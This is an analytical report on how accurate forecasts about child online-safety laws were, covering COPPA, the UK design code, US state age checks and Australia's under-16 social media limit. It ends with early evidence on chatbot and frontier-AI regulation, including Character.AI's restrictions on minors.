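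Some services have blocked whole states, which cuts off adults as well as children. Pornhub did this in most states that require age checks, and a social network did the same in Mississippi in August 2025.

### Services that withdrew

Bluesky, a small competitor of X, blocked every visitor from Mississippi on 22 August 2025. A state law passed in 2024 requires services where users post content to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and to obtain a parent's consent for minors. Bluesky said its team was too small to build such a system while the law was still being challenged in court, and predicted that the law would entrench the largest companies. Dreamwidth, an online journal service, also said it would block the state temporarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*.

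Bluesky complied with the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires it to check only users who want to see sensitive or adult content. It also announced age checks in South Dakota and Wyoming (EFF, 2025). It objected to Mississippi's law because it would have had to check every user and keep track of which ones were children. Its withdrawal from Mississippi is therefore better evidence against that state's requirements than against age checks in general.

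The block lasted until 8 December 2025, when Bluesky reopened to adults only. According to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*, users now give their name, address and date of birth, and prove their age with a credit card, a photo of an ID or the last four digits of their Social Security number. Minors are still blocked, although the law would allow them to join with a parent's permission. Route Fifty's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025) reports that Bluesky adopted the same policy in Australia.

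The Mississippi Free Press interviewed six Bluesky users, four of whom used a VPN to reach the site during the block. Another found that it still worked on her phone's mobile data. People who agree to an interview about Bluesky are probably keener on it than most users, so the typical user may have stopped using it.

Bluesky had predicted that large companies would cope with the Mississippi law because they could afford the checks it required. They did cope, but by December none of the largest platforms had introduced the checks, and Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X would not say whether they were working on them. Meta said only that it was assessing its options while the case went through the courts. Bluesky obeyed the law, lost users and then paid for checks, while its big rivals seem to have done neither. EFF treats Bluesky and Dreamwidth as proof of a pattern in which age-check laws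 push small communities offline. Two services are too few to prove a pattern, but they do show that some services withdraw.

The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British visitors on 30 September 2025, about three weeks after the ICO told its owner, MediaLab, that it intended to fine the company. The ICO called the block a commercial decision and said that leaving did not cancel liability for past breaches. Imgur was still closed to British visitors when the fine arrived in February 2026. This sequence fits a forecast that services would leave if the law was enforced, but other companies that the ICO fined, such as Reddit and TikTok, stayed.

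Some small British forums closed before anyone had enforced the Online Safety Act. In December 2024 the volunteer who ran Microcosm, which hosted a London cycling forum and some 300 other small communities, announced that it would shut in March 2025, the day before the Act's first duties began. The operator cited personal liability for what other people posted. The first duties concerned illegal content, and the child-safety duties did not begin until July, so this should not be counted as a closure caused by age checks.

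The Act's effect on such closures is also hard to measure. A forum that announces its closure may survive if another volunteer takes it over. Operators who close in protest are more likely to publicize their decision than those who spend a weekend on the paperwork and carry on. A volunteer who has run a forum for 15 years may have been ready to stop anyway. Estimating the effect would require a list of small forums compiled before the Act, to check how many survived and compare them with similar forums in a country without such a law.

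### What the US courts decided about speech

Opponents also predicted that these laws would restrict lawful speech. Judges rule on whether a restriction is permissible, which is a different question from whether it occurred.

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks on pornography sites by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The justices disagreed about which legal test to apply. Under "strict scrutiny", which few laws pass, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure could protect children as well. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied the easier "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. He reasoned that states may keep material that is obscene for minors away from them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do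 it, as it is for alcohol. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny because adults have a constitutional right to view the material.

The majority accepted that the law burdened adults but held that the burden was lawful. The critics were therefore wrong to predict that the courts would find such laws unconstitutional, but the ruling did not refute their prediction that some adults would stop visiting lawful sites.

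Social media laws have fared worse, because they mostly restrict speech that minors may lawfully see. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reported that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has successfully challenged age-verification laws around the country. In spring 2025, for example, federal judges struck down Arkansas and Ohio laws that required parental consent for minors to open accounts.

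Judge Sul Ozerden blocked the Mississippi law just before it was due to take effect in July 2024, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court let it take effect while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order even though he thought the law "likely unconstitutional", because NetChoice had not shown that its members would suffer enough harm in the meantime. Bluesky withdrew from the state that month, a harm caused by a law that the courts may still strike down.

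### California's design code

California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code in 2022, modeled on Britain's. It would have required companies to assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful content. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on it in 2024 and again in 2026.

In the first ruling, the court thought the assessments likely to violate the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express opinions about content. NetChoice said that the requirement would have forced services to restrict lawful speech "for all ages". The American Civil Liberties Union, which had also objected to COPPA's rules on chat rooms, welcomed the ruling, but the ACLU of Northern California stressed in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* that ordinary privacy rules often survive such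 challenges. For instance, a limit on how long a company may keep a child's location does not depend on what anyone says.

The second ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) of 12 March, was mixed. NetChoice had challenged the law "on its face", meaning in all its applications at once, and such challenges are hard to win. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court held that NetChoice had not met the standard for a facial challenge to the law's definition of the services it covers or to its requirement to estimate users' ages. But the court kept the block on certain limits on the use of children's data and on the ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, because those provisions were probably too vague for a company to know what they prohibited.

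Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling will affect similar laws. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the same terms appear in other states' codes, which could invite new lawsuits. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argued that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms, and that California could amend its law without losing the substance. Ariel Fox Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the code for the children's group Common Sense Media, argued in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court had largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to invalidate two Californian laws, the code and a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds that the court upheld in September 2025.

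None of this shows whether California's code would help or harm anyone. Holland & Knight noted that the state had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case and that the code might stay unenforceable for some time. Three and a half years after the code passed, nobody knew whether estimating every user's age would drive adults away from Californian websites.

### The hearing in Australia's High Court

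Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found in it an implied freedom of political communication. A law may burden that freedom if the burden is proportionate to a legitimate aim. In documents filed in the Reddit case, the government accepted that the minimum age limits how young people take part in political discussion online (Sinha, 2026, *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*). Both sides therefore agree that the law restricts speech, as forecast, but disagree about how much and whether the benefits justify it.

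At the hearing on 3 and 4 November 2026, Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, said that losing an account stops a teenager from posting or replying, which he called "a very profound restriction on political debate". He also called the law "inept" because it left out gaming sites where bullying takes place and because children without accounts can still see vast amounts of material, as reported in AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Stephen Lloyd, for the government, argued that the burden was "indirect and modest in extent" because children could still view some content without an account.

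eSafety's survey found that most children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms, so Lloyd has good evidence that the law restricts little of what children read. The same finding weakens the case for the law's benefits, because a child who can still watch TikTok can still lose sleep over it. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reports that Lloyd also said the law had proven positive effects. That goes beyond eSafety's own results after three months, which showed no clear improvement in wellbeing. He was more cautious about why so many children still had accounts, saying it was unclear whether the technology was weak or the platforms had failed to use it. eSafety had mainly blamed the platforms.

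The court could also decide the cases on narrower grounds. Reddit argues that it should not be on the list because it does not rely on networks of friends. The constitutional lawyer Luke Beck (2025), in *Australia*, thought the judges were unlikely to agree, since Reddit's home page advertises "authentic human connection". If Reddit won only on that point, the limit would still cover the other nine platforms. In the other case, the judges must first decide whether the Digital Freedom Project is entitled to sue, according to the High Court of Australia's *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*. Two 15-year-olds had sued alongside it but left for fear of having to pay legal costs if the case failed, ABC News reported.

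By early December the court had listed no judgment. Its decision will be final, because no higher court can hear an appeal.

### Laws that never took effect

A law that a judge blocks produces no outcomes, so neither its critics' forecasts nor its supporters' can be tested.

| Law | Position in the courts | Can anyone test the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas age checks on pornography sites | Upheld in June 2025 | Yes |
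| Mississippi age checks on social media | In force from August 2025 while the case continues | Only in part, because the largest platforms had not complied by December 2025 |
| Arkansas and Ohio parental consent laws | Struck down by federal judges in 2025 | No |
| California design code | Blocked in part, with enforcement of the rest uncertain in March 2026 | Not yet |
| Australian minimum age | In force, judgment pending | Yes, for as long as it lasts |

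American judges are more likely to block laws that restrict a lot of speech, and critics made their most alarming forecasts about those laws. Studying only the laws in force can therefore understate how often child-safety laws would cause harm. Suppose states pass five mild laws and five strict ones, and one mild law and four strict ones would cause serious harm, a rate of 5 in 10. If judges block four of the strict laws, three of which would have caused harm, a researcher who studies only the six remaining laws finds a rate of 2 in 6 and concludes that critics exaggerate.

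Supporters lose evidence too, because a strict law might have protected more children than a mild one. The British laws are useful because UK courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so strict rules can run long enough to produce results. But they can't fully replace the American cases, because California added provisions to the British code it copied, and British companies had no First Amendment to invoke against that code.

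Australia has a year of results partly because the Digital Freedom Project withdrew its request to suspend the under-16 social media limit before the limit began, as ChannelNews' *Reddit Kicks Off High Court Challenge To Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban* reported. If the High Court now strikes down the limit, it will end before eSafety has finished evaluating it, and supporters' forecasts of long-term benefits will also go untested.

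## How accurate the forecasts were and why they missed

The table covers 26 of the main forecasts, grouped by kind of effect. Strong evidence means researchers could compare affected people or producers with unaffected ones, or the outcome is on public record. Moderate evidence comes from surveys or counts without a comparison group. Weak evidence comes from company statements, single incidents or figures with another likely explanation.

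| Kind of effect | Law | Side | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and exit | COPPA | Critics | Small children's sites would face high costs and lose traffic | Could not be tested | – |
| Cost and exit | COPPA (YouTube settlement) | Critics | Creators would make fewer and cheaper children's videos | Occurred | Strong |
| Cost and exit | COPPA (YouTube settlement) | Critics | Many children's channels would stop | Occurred in part | Moderate |
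| Cost and exit | COPPA (YouTube settlement) | Critics | Children's videos would disappear | Did not occur | Strong |
| Cost and exit | UK code | Critics | Online news would collapse | Could not be tested | – |
| Cost and exit | UK code | Critics | Small firms would struggle most | Occurred in part | Weak |
| Cost and exit | UK code | Critics | Services and investment would go abroad | Could not be tested | – |
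| Evasion | COPPA | Critics | Children would lie about their age | Occurred | Moderate |
| Evasion | US state laws | Critics | People would use VPNs to reach blocked sites | Occurred | Strong, for adults |
| Evasion | Australian limit | Teenagers | Most under-16s would stay on social media | Occurred | Moderate |
| Displacement | US state laws | Critics | Viewers would move to sites that ignored the law | Occurred | Strong, for adults |
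| Displacement | US state laws | Critics | Viewers would move to obscure, riskier sites | Did not occur | Moderate, for eight weeks |
| Displacement | Australian limit | Critics | Children would move to "darker digital spaces" | Could not be tested | – |
| Loss of privacy | Age checks in general | Critics | Identity documents would leak | Occurred in part | Weak |
| Loss of privacy | UK code | Critics | Services would collect more personal data | Occurred in part | Weak |
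| Over-blocking | US state laws | Critics | Adults would lose access to lawful sites | Occurred | Strong |
| Isolation | COPPA | Critics | Children would lose email and chat | Occurred in part | Weak |
| Isolation | Australian limit | Critics | Children would lose touch with friends and support | Could not be tested | – |
| Isolation | Australian limit | Critics | Children would hide their use from adults | Occurred in part | Weak |
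| Benefit | COPPA | Supporters | Parents would control what companies learned about their children | Occurred in part | Weak |
| Benefit | COPPA | Supporters | Secure online consent would arrive within about two years | Did not occur | Strong |
| Benefit | UK code | Supporters | Services would give children safer default settings | Occurred in part | Moderate |
| Benefit | UK code | Supporters | Children would come to less harm | Could not be tested | – |
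| Benefit | US state laws | Supporters | Minors would lose easy access to pornography | Could not be tested | – |
| Benefit | Australian limit | Supporters | Platforms would close under-16s' accounts | Occurred in part | Moderate |
| Benefit | Australian limit | Supporters | Sleep and mental health would improve | Could not be tested | – |

Counting by kind of effect gives:

| Kind of effect | Occurred | In part | Did not occur | Could not be tested |
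|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and exit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Evasion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of privacy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-blocking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All harms | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Benefits | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 14 testable forecasts of harm, 12 came true at least in part. Three of the four testable forecasts of benefits also came true, but only in part. This comparison makes the critics look more accurate than they were, because many of their forecasts were easier to fulfil. A single leak is enough to fulfil the forecast that identity documents would leak, while the forecast that parents would control what companies learned fails if many parents don't have that control.

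The sample is also small, and hindsight influenced which forecasts it includes. Forecasts survive because a journalist or campaigner quoted them, and people who expect a law to do very little rarely publicize that view. Most of the forecasters were advocates, who tend to talk about the effects that help their case.

The counts also depend on how one divides up a forecast. Aylo's warning about where Pornhub's viewers would go counts as one correct forecast, because they moved to rival sites, and one incorrect forecast, because they did not move to obscure ones. If counted as a single forecast, it would be partly correct.

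All three forecasts of evasion came true, but that alone is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable. If only 37 percent of them came true in general, all three would still come true about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### Which patterns hold up

Critics' most dramatic predictions, such as that children's videos would disappear, got the direction of the effect right but overstated its size. Australian children in eSafety's panel also expected more harm, and more benefit, than they later reported.

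Few critics estimated how large the harms would be, and some of the numerical forecasts were too high while others were too low. Bursztyn and colleagues forecast that the share of teenagers staying off social media would fall to about 15 percent, but it fell to about 5 percent. The ICO's cost estimate of £60 million for the UK code was probably too low, and so was the FTC's estimate of 60 hours, at least for larger sites. Critics' dramatic language overstated the harms, and official cost estimates left a lot out.

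Forecasts of evasion were clearly more accurate than forecasts of collapse. Evasion only requires many people to do something easy, such as typing a different birth year. It was also easy to predict by 2024, when children had been lying about their age online for more than two decades. An industry collapses only if most firms fail to adapt and the regulator refuses to compromise, and neither happened in the cases above.

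Even specialists find it hard to foresee how firms will adapt to a rule. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers studies of 13 major rules issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Something similar happened with the child-safety laws. Congress wanted COPPA to make websites ask parents for consent, but many sites banned under-13s instead. In most of the states that required Pornhub to check ages, it blocked everyone.

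Rules about what companies produce changed the product. YouTube's creators made fewer children's videos, and large platforms changed their default settings around the time the UK code took full effect. Rules about who may use a service mostly changed how people reached it, and most of the people covered by Facebook's minimum age, the state laws and the Australian limit kept using similar services.

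The difference seems to depend on whether someone has both a reason to undo the change and an easy way to do it. Few children want personalised ads back, and a viewer can't make a creator film another cartoon, but a 14-year-old who loses Snapchat has a strong reason to get it back and several ways of doing so. The legal duty does not explain the difference, since all of these laws put it on companies.

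The pattern has exceptions on both sides. The FTC said that Disney's mislabelled children's videos kept their targeted ads. The state laws cut by about a tenth the time that adults in Brown and colleagues' data spent on the top adult sites.

### Forecasts that assume the law will be obeyed

Supporters of the Australian limit expected better sleep, and critics expected loneliness. Both effects depended on children losing their accounts, and most kept them. eSafety's evaluation plan listed this condition, along with support from parents and shifting social norms, but most public forecasts on both sides left it out.

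A forecaster can make it explicit by splitting the chance of harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(obeyed) × P(harm if obeyed) + P(not obeyed) × P(harm if not obeyed)

Take a child with a social media account, and let "obeyed" mean that platforms close all her accounts. Suppose a critic thinks that she then has a 40 percent chance of becoming seriously isolated, against 5 percent if she keeps an account. The critic also assumes that platforms will close the accounts of nine children in ten:

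0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365, or about 37 percent

In fact, only about a quarter of the account holders in eSafety's panel had no account after three months. Putting that share into the formula gives:

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1375, or about 14 percent

The critic's overall forecast would have been more than twice the actual figure, even if the critic was exactly right about how losing an account affects a child. A supporter who expected better sleep could be wrong in the same way. Anyone judging either forecast needs to know which number was wrong, because a wrong guess about compliance isn't evidence of whether social media helps or harms children.

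There is a little evidence on harm among teenagers who obey. In a policy brief on their surveys, Bursztyn and colleagues report that those who stayed off social media found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored. But most of their friends were still on it. If nearly everyone left, friends would have to find another way to talk, so staying off might harm each of them less.

Poor compliance with a law can itself cause harm. One teenager told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." One parent described family arguments over why their child's friends still had accounts when their child did not.

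The formula is too simple to predict displacement because it assumes that either every site obeys or none does. Viewers moved from Pornhub to XVideos because Pornhub obeyed and XVideos didn't. Forecasting displacement therefore requires predicting which services will obey.

### Scoring a forecast

None of the 26 forecasts included a numerical probability, so it is impossible to measure how overconfident the forecasters were. Daniel Angus said there was a very good chance of a move to darker parts of the internet. Open Rights Group said only that age checks "could" become a barrier to adults, which is compatible with almost any outcome.

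If forecasters did give probabilities, the standard way to mark them would be the Brier score. For a single event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Take the claim "Most under-16 account holders will have no account after three months". It did not happen, so the outcome is 0:

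| Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 0)² | 0.25 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 0)² | 0.09 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 90 percent scores nine times as badly as one who said 30 percent, although the error is only three times as large.

One event can't show whether a forecaster is any good, since the person who said 30 percent might have guessed. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If someone says "80 percent" about ten different events, about eight of them should happen. In that case the average score is:

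0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

If only six happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and the average is:

0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.024 + 0.256 = 0.28

That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by saying "50 percent" every time. An advocate who is right more often than not can still score worse than 0.25 by giving every warning with great confidence.

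If a quarter of predicted harms occur, a forecaster who gives each one a 25 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to worry about. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely harms from unlikely ones.

Scoring a forecast requires a yes-or-no outcome, but 9 of the 26 verdicts above are "in part". To be scored, "many channels will stop" would have to be restated as something like "at least 15 percent of channels that make only children's videos will release nothing in 2020". The raw figure was 17.5 percent, so that forecast would count as correct, but it would count as wrong if the threshold were 20 percent.

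### How well people forecast the cost of other rules

Economists have compared forecasts with outcomes for a much larger set of rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The best-known study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), compared official cost estimates for 28 rules with later assessments. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

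In the 1999 draft of the study, an estimate counted as accurate if the later figure fell within the estimate's stated margin of error or within 25 percent of the estimate. Others have since copied the 25 percent test. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, used a similar test on a newer set of federal rules and checked whether the rules had delivered the predicted benefits.

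Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten such surveys. They include a 2005 study by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking, and a 1997 study by Hart Hodges, who looked at forecasts by the affected industries. The main results are:

| Study | What it checked | Cases | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Regulators' total costs | 28 | 14 | 3 |
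| OMB | Regulators' costs | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Hodges | Industry's costs | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Morgenstern | Regulators' costs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Regulators' benefits | 18 | 10 | 6 |

The remaining cases were accurate or unclear. Industry's forecasts were the worst by far, and 11 of the 12 were more than double the later cost. In one example from Harrington and colleagues' draft, industry had put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide pollution at up to $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150 by the late 1990s.

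These studies share some of the weaknesses of the child-safety record. They overlap, since nine of OMB's cases came from Harrington and colleagues. Five of the six cost estimates that Morgenstern found too high were for energy standards on household appliances, so they are hardly five independent tests. Researchers also study the rules that have data, and Morgenstern warns that they may prefer cases likely to yield a publishable result.

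Simpson's more basic objection is that a forecaster's estimates can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $300 million. The average is $100 million (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300), so that is the unbiased estimate. It will be too high 80 percent of the time and far too low the rest.

Morgenstern reports that in 2013 the price of credits under a renewable fuel rule exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes and detected no bias, though that is a small sample for such a test. He thought the estimates' inaccuracy was a bigger problem than bias.

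Harrington and colleagues found that official estimates of the cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high for rules by the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency. Total costs were lower than estimated mainly because the rules achieved less than planned, in some cases because firms did not fully comply. Incomplete compliance was the main reason steel companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens.

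The same reasoning applies to the Australian limit, which left most accounts open. Low observed harm is therefore poor evidence that obeying a law does little harm, unless someone has checked that companies obeyed it.

The other main reason forecasts missed is that people adapt. In the 1970s, US regulators considered a limit on a chemical in beef, and one estimate at the time was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to avoid this and destroyed three. Forecasters tend to estimate the cost of a law as if everyone will carry on as before and pay it. This is probably also why some YouTube viewers expected children's videos to disappear.

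Halving every industry forecast would be a mistake. YouTube creators forecast a 60 to 90 percent fall in ad revenue, and half of that is 30 to 45 percent, well short of the 73 percent fall in ad prices that one creator later reported. But the creators' forecast was based on a trial, unlike most industry warnings.

The environmental record is also of little help in judging regulators' cost estimates for child-safety laws, which had mostly different flaws. The EPA tried to estimate the cost of what firms would have to install, whereas the FTC and the ICO left out most of the costs that worried companies. Nobody has since measured the full cost of either law, so the estimates can't be checked.

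### Warnings meant to change the law

People who warn legislators about a bill usually want to change it. If the warning works, the forecast is never tested. DMG Media's warning about the draft UK code may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the harm it predicted.

This is normal in rulemaking. The 1999 draft by Harrington and colleagues cites a review of twelve US rules, all of which changed in ways that reduced their cost before they became final. Agencies did not always update their cost estimates to match, so the estimates later looked too high.

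Delay can also make a forecast miss. When an industry warns that a rule will bankrupt it, the government may postpone the rule, giving engineers time to find a cheaper way to comply. People then mock the warning, though it might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect at once. The UK code gave companies a year to prepare, which may have helped them in this way.

Supporters have the opposite motive. Robert Moses, who ran New York's major public works for decades, reportedly understated the cost of his projects deliberately, then asked for more money once building had begun. None of the evidence above shows that supporters of child-safety laws deliberately understated the problems. But a minister who wants a bill passed has little reason to dwell on how many children will keep their accounts. Albanese did say before the Australian limit began that it would not work perfectly.

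A forecaster's motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether the forecast was right. Aylo and the VPN companies had money at stake, and they correctly predicted that many people would use VPNs. The FTC had much less to gain from its forecast that secure online consent was about two years away, and it was wrong.

Actions that hurt a forecaster's own business are a better clue to whether its forecast was sincere. Bolt removed about 50,000 young users in 2000, and Bluesky gave up all its users in Mississippi for more than three months in 2025. A company that only wanted to scare legislators could have done so without losing users. Still, these actions show only how the laws affected those two companies, and larger companies with more lawyers often did not withdraw.

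## What the record implies for forecasts about AI regulation

Companies and campaigners are now making similar forecasts about two groups of AI laws. One restricts how minors use chatbots, especially companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character in long personal conversations. The other puts duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these laws took effect in 2026 or have not started yet, so it is too early to know most outcomes. The best early evidence comes from Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that restricted its young users in November 2025, when no law required it to.

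### New limits on minors' chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion-chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users whom the company knows to be minors get extra protection, such as regular reminders to take a break. As under COPPA, a child who types a false birth date may get no extra protection. California soon moved to close this gap with SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the minors' protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

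New York followed in October. Its law bars chatbots from posing as companions to children, requires age checks and restricts features for under-18s, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). In the US Senate, Josh Hawley has proposed banning under-18s from companion apps nationwide.

In Australia, by contrast, industry codes registered with eSafety have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children since March 2026. An amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill would also require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy, but would not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Parliament passed the bill only on 25 November, so there are no outcomes to report.

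Some forecasts about these laws are too vague to check. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reported that critics accused the Australian government of creating an "Orwellian" system of censorship, but the critics did not name anything that would prove them wrong. The forecasts about Character.AI are easier to check.

### What followed Character.AI's limits

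On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would cap under-18s' open-ended chats at two hours a day and end them by 25 November. The company then had more than 6 million daily users, who averaged 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform. Within weeks, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) and a TIME interview with the chief executive recorded several forecasts.

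| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karandeep Anand, then chief executive of Character.AI | Some users might leave, perhaps for less careful platforms | Some did, but nobody has counted them |
| Anand | Open-ended chat for under-18s would return once the technology improved | Not so far, and he set no date |
| Kathleen Farley, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | More companies could adopt age checks | Too vague to score |
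| Meetali Jain, Tech Justice Law Project | The next wave of lawsuits would probably focus on harm to adults | Checkable from plaintiffs' ages, but there seems to be no published count |

Character.AI's restrictions still let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters, according to eSafety. The Kentucky Attorney General argued in a complaint against the company that the restrictions were therefore not a complete ban. Some minors probably kept chatting too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, reports that a false age was enough to get around the restrictions and that young people still gained access, though its evidence for the latter is anecdotal.

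The displacement Anand feared did occur. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and developers of small chatbot sites recruiting users there. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed checked age only with a tick box. Noé Campo's site, Seewa AI, told users their conversations were encrypted, although he could read all of them. Another developer, Minh Luong, let users connect models whose safety restrictions had been removed.

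Nobody has measured how many teenagers moved. Campo had nearly 400 users, and Luong's site had 100,000, which is less than 2 percent of Character.AI's daily users. Luong collected no data on age, so his total doesn't show how many were minors. Larger uncensored services also picked up some of the banned users. Still, the developers' accounts are better evidence of a move to "darker digital spaces" than critics of the Australian limit have, because the developers described recruiting the displaced users themselves.

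Critics of age limits also predict distress and isolation. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied posts in 44 Reddit communities around 19 changes to AI companions, including shutdowns and new restrictions. They compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it, and used Reddit discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for unrelated trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent. The odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by 11.5 percent, but the margin of error includes no rise.

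The second increase is small in absolute terms. If 2 percent of posts expressed suicidal feelings before a change, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2 percent. The rise was larger when a change removed or restricted the features that sustained users' relationships with their companions.

Do and colleagues mostly chose changes that had provoked complaints, so their results may overstate the effect of a typical change. The pooled result also doesn't isolate the effect of Character.AI's limits, and adults wrote many of the posts. But the result is evidence that a restriction meant to protect vulnerable users can upset some of them, at least for two weeks. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user objected that many teens use these apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for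 sexual content.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company's filings say that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy could still look like the exit that critics of regulation predict, because *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) mentions "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

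Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from Koebler's article, puts Character.AI's spending on computing at $13.8 million a month in 2024, more than twice its highest monthly revenue. The limits may have made the losses worse but did not start them. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that under-18s' accounts would not transfer.

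### Duties on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce severe risks. Several Californian AI bills from 2026 go further, and the governor had signed some on independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

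Some of the best-known warnings about such rules came from AI companies:

- In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. ChatGPT is still available there.
- In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it.
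- In July 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta said that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign the code.

Altman's warning was conditional, and its condition has not been met. Kwon's warning cannot be tested, for the same reason as DMG Media's warning about the draft UK code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California under SB 53, but this is weak evidence against his warning because SB 53 is much milder than the bill he was writing about.

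Kaplan's forecast is the most useful of the three because researchers could test it by comparing launch dates. If the EU's AI rules slow deployment, new models should reach users later in the EU than in the UK, which kept similar data protection law but has no AI Act. A delay in both places would suggest that data protection law or ordinary product planning was the cause. This comparison wouldn't settle Kaplan's claim about development, since a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

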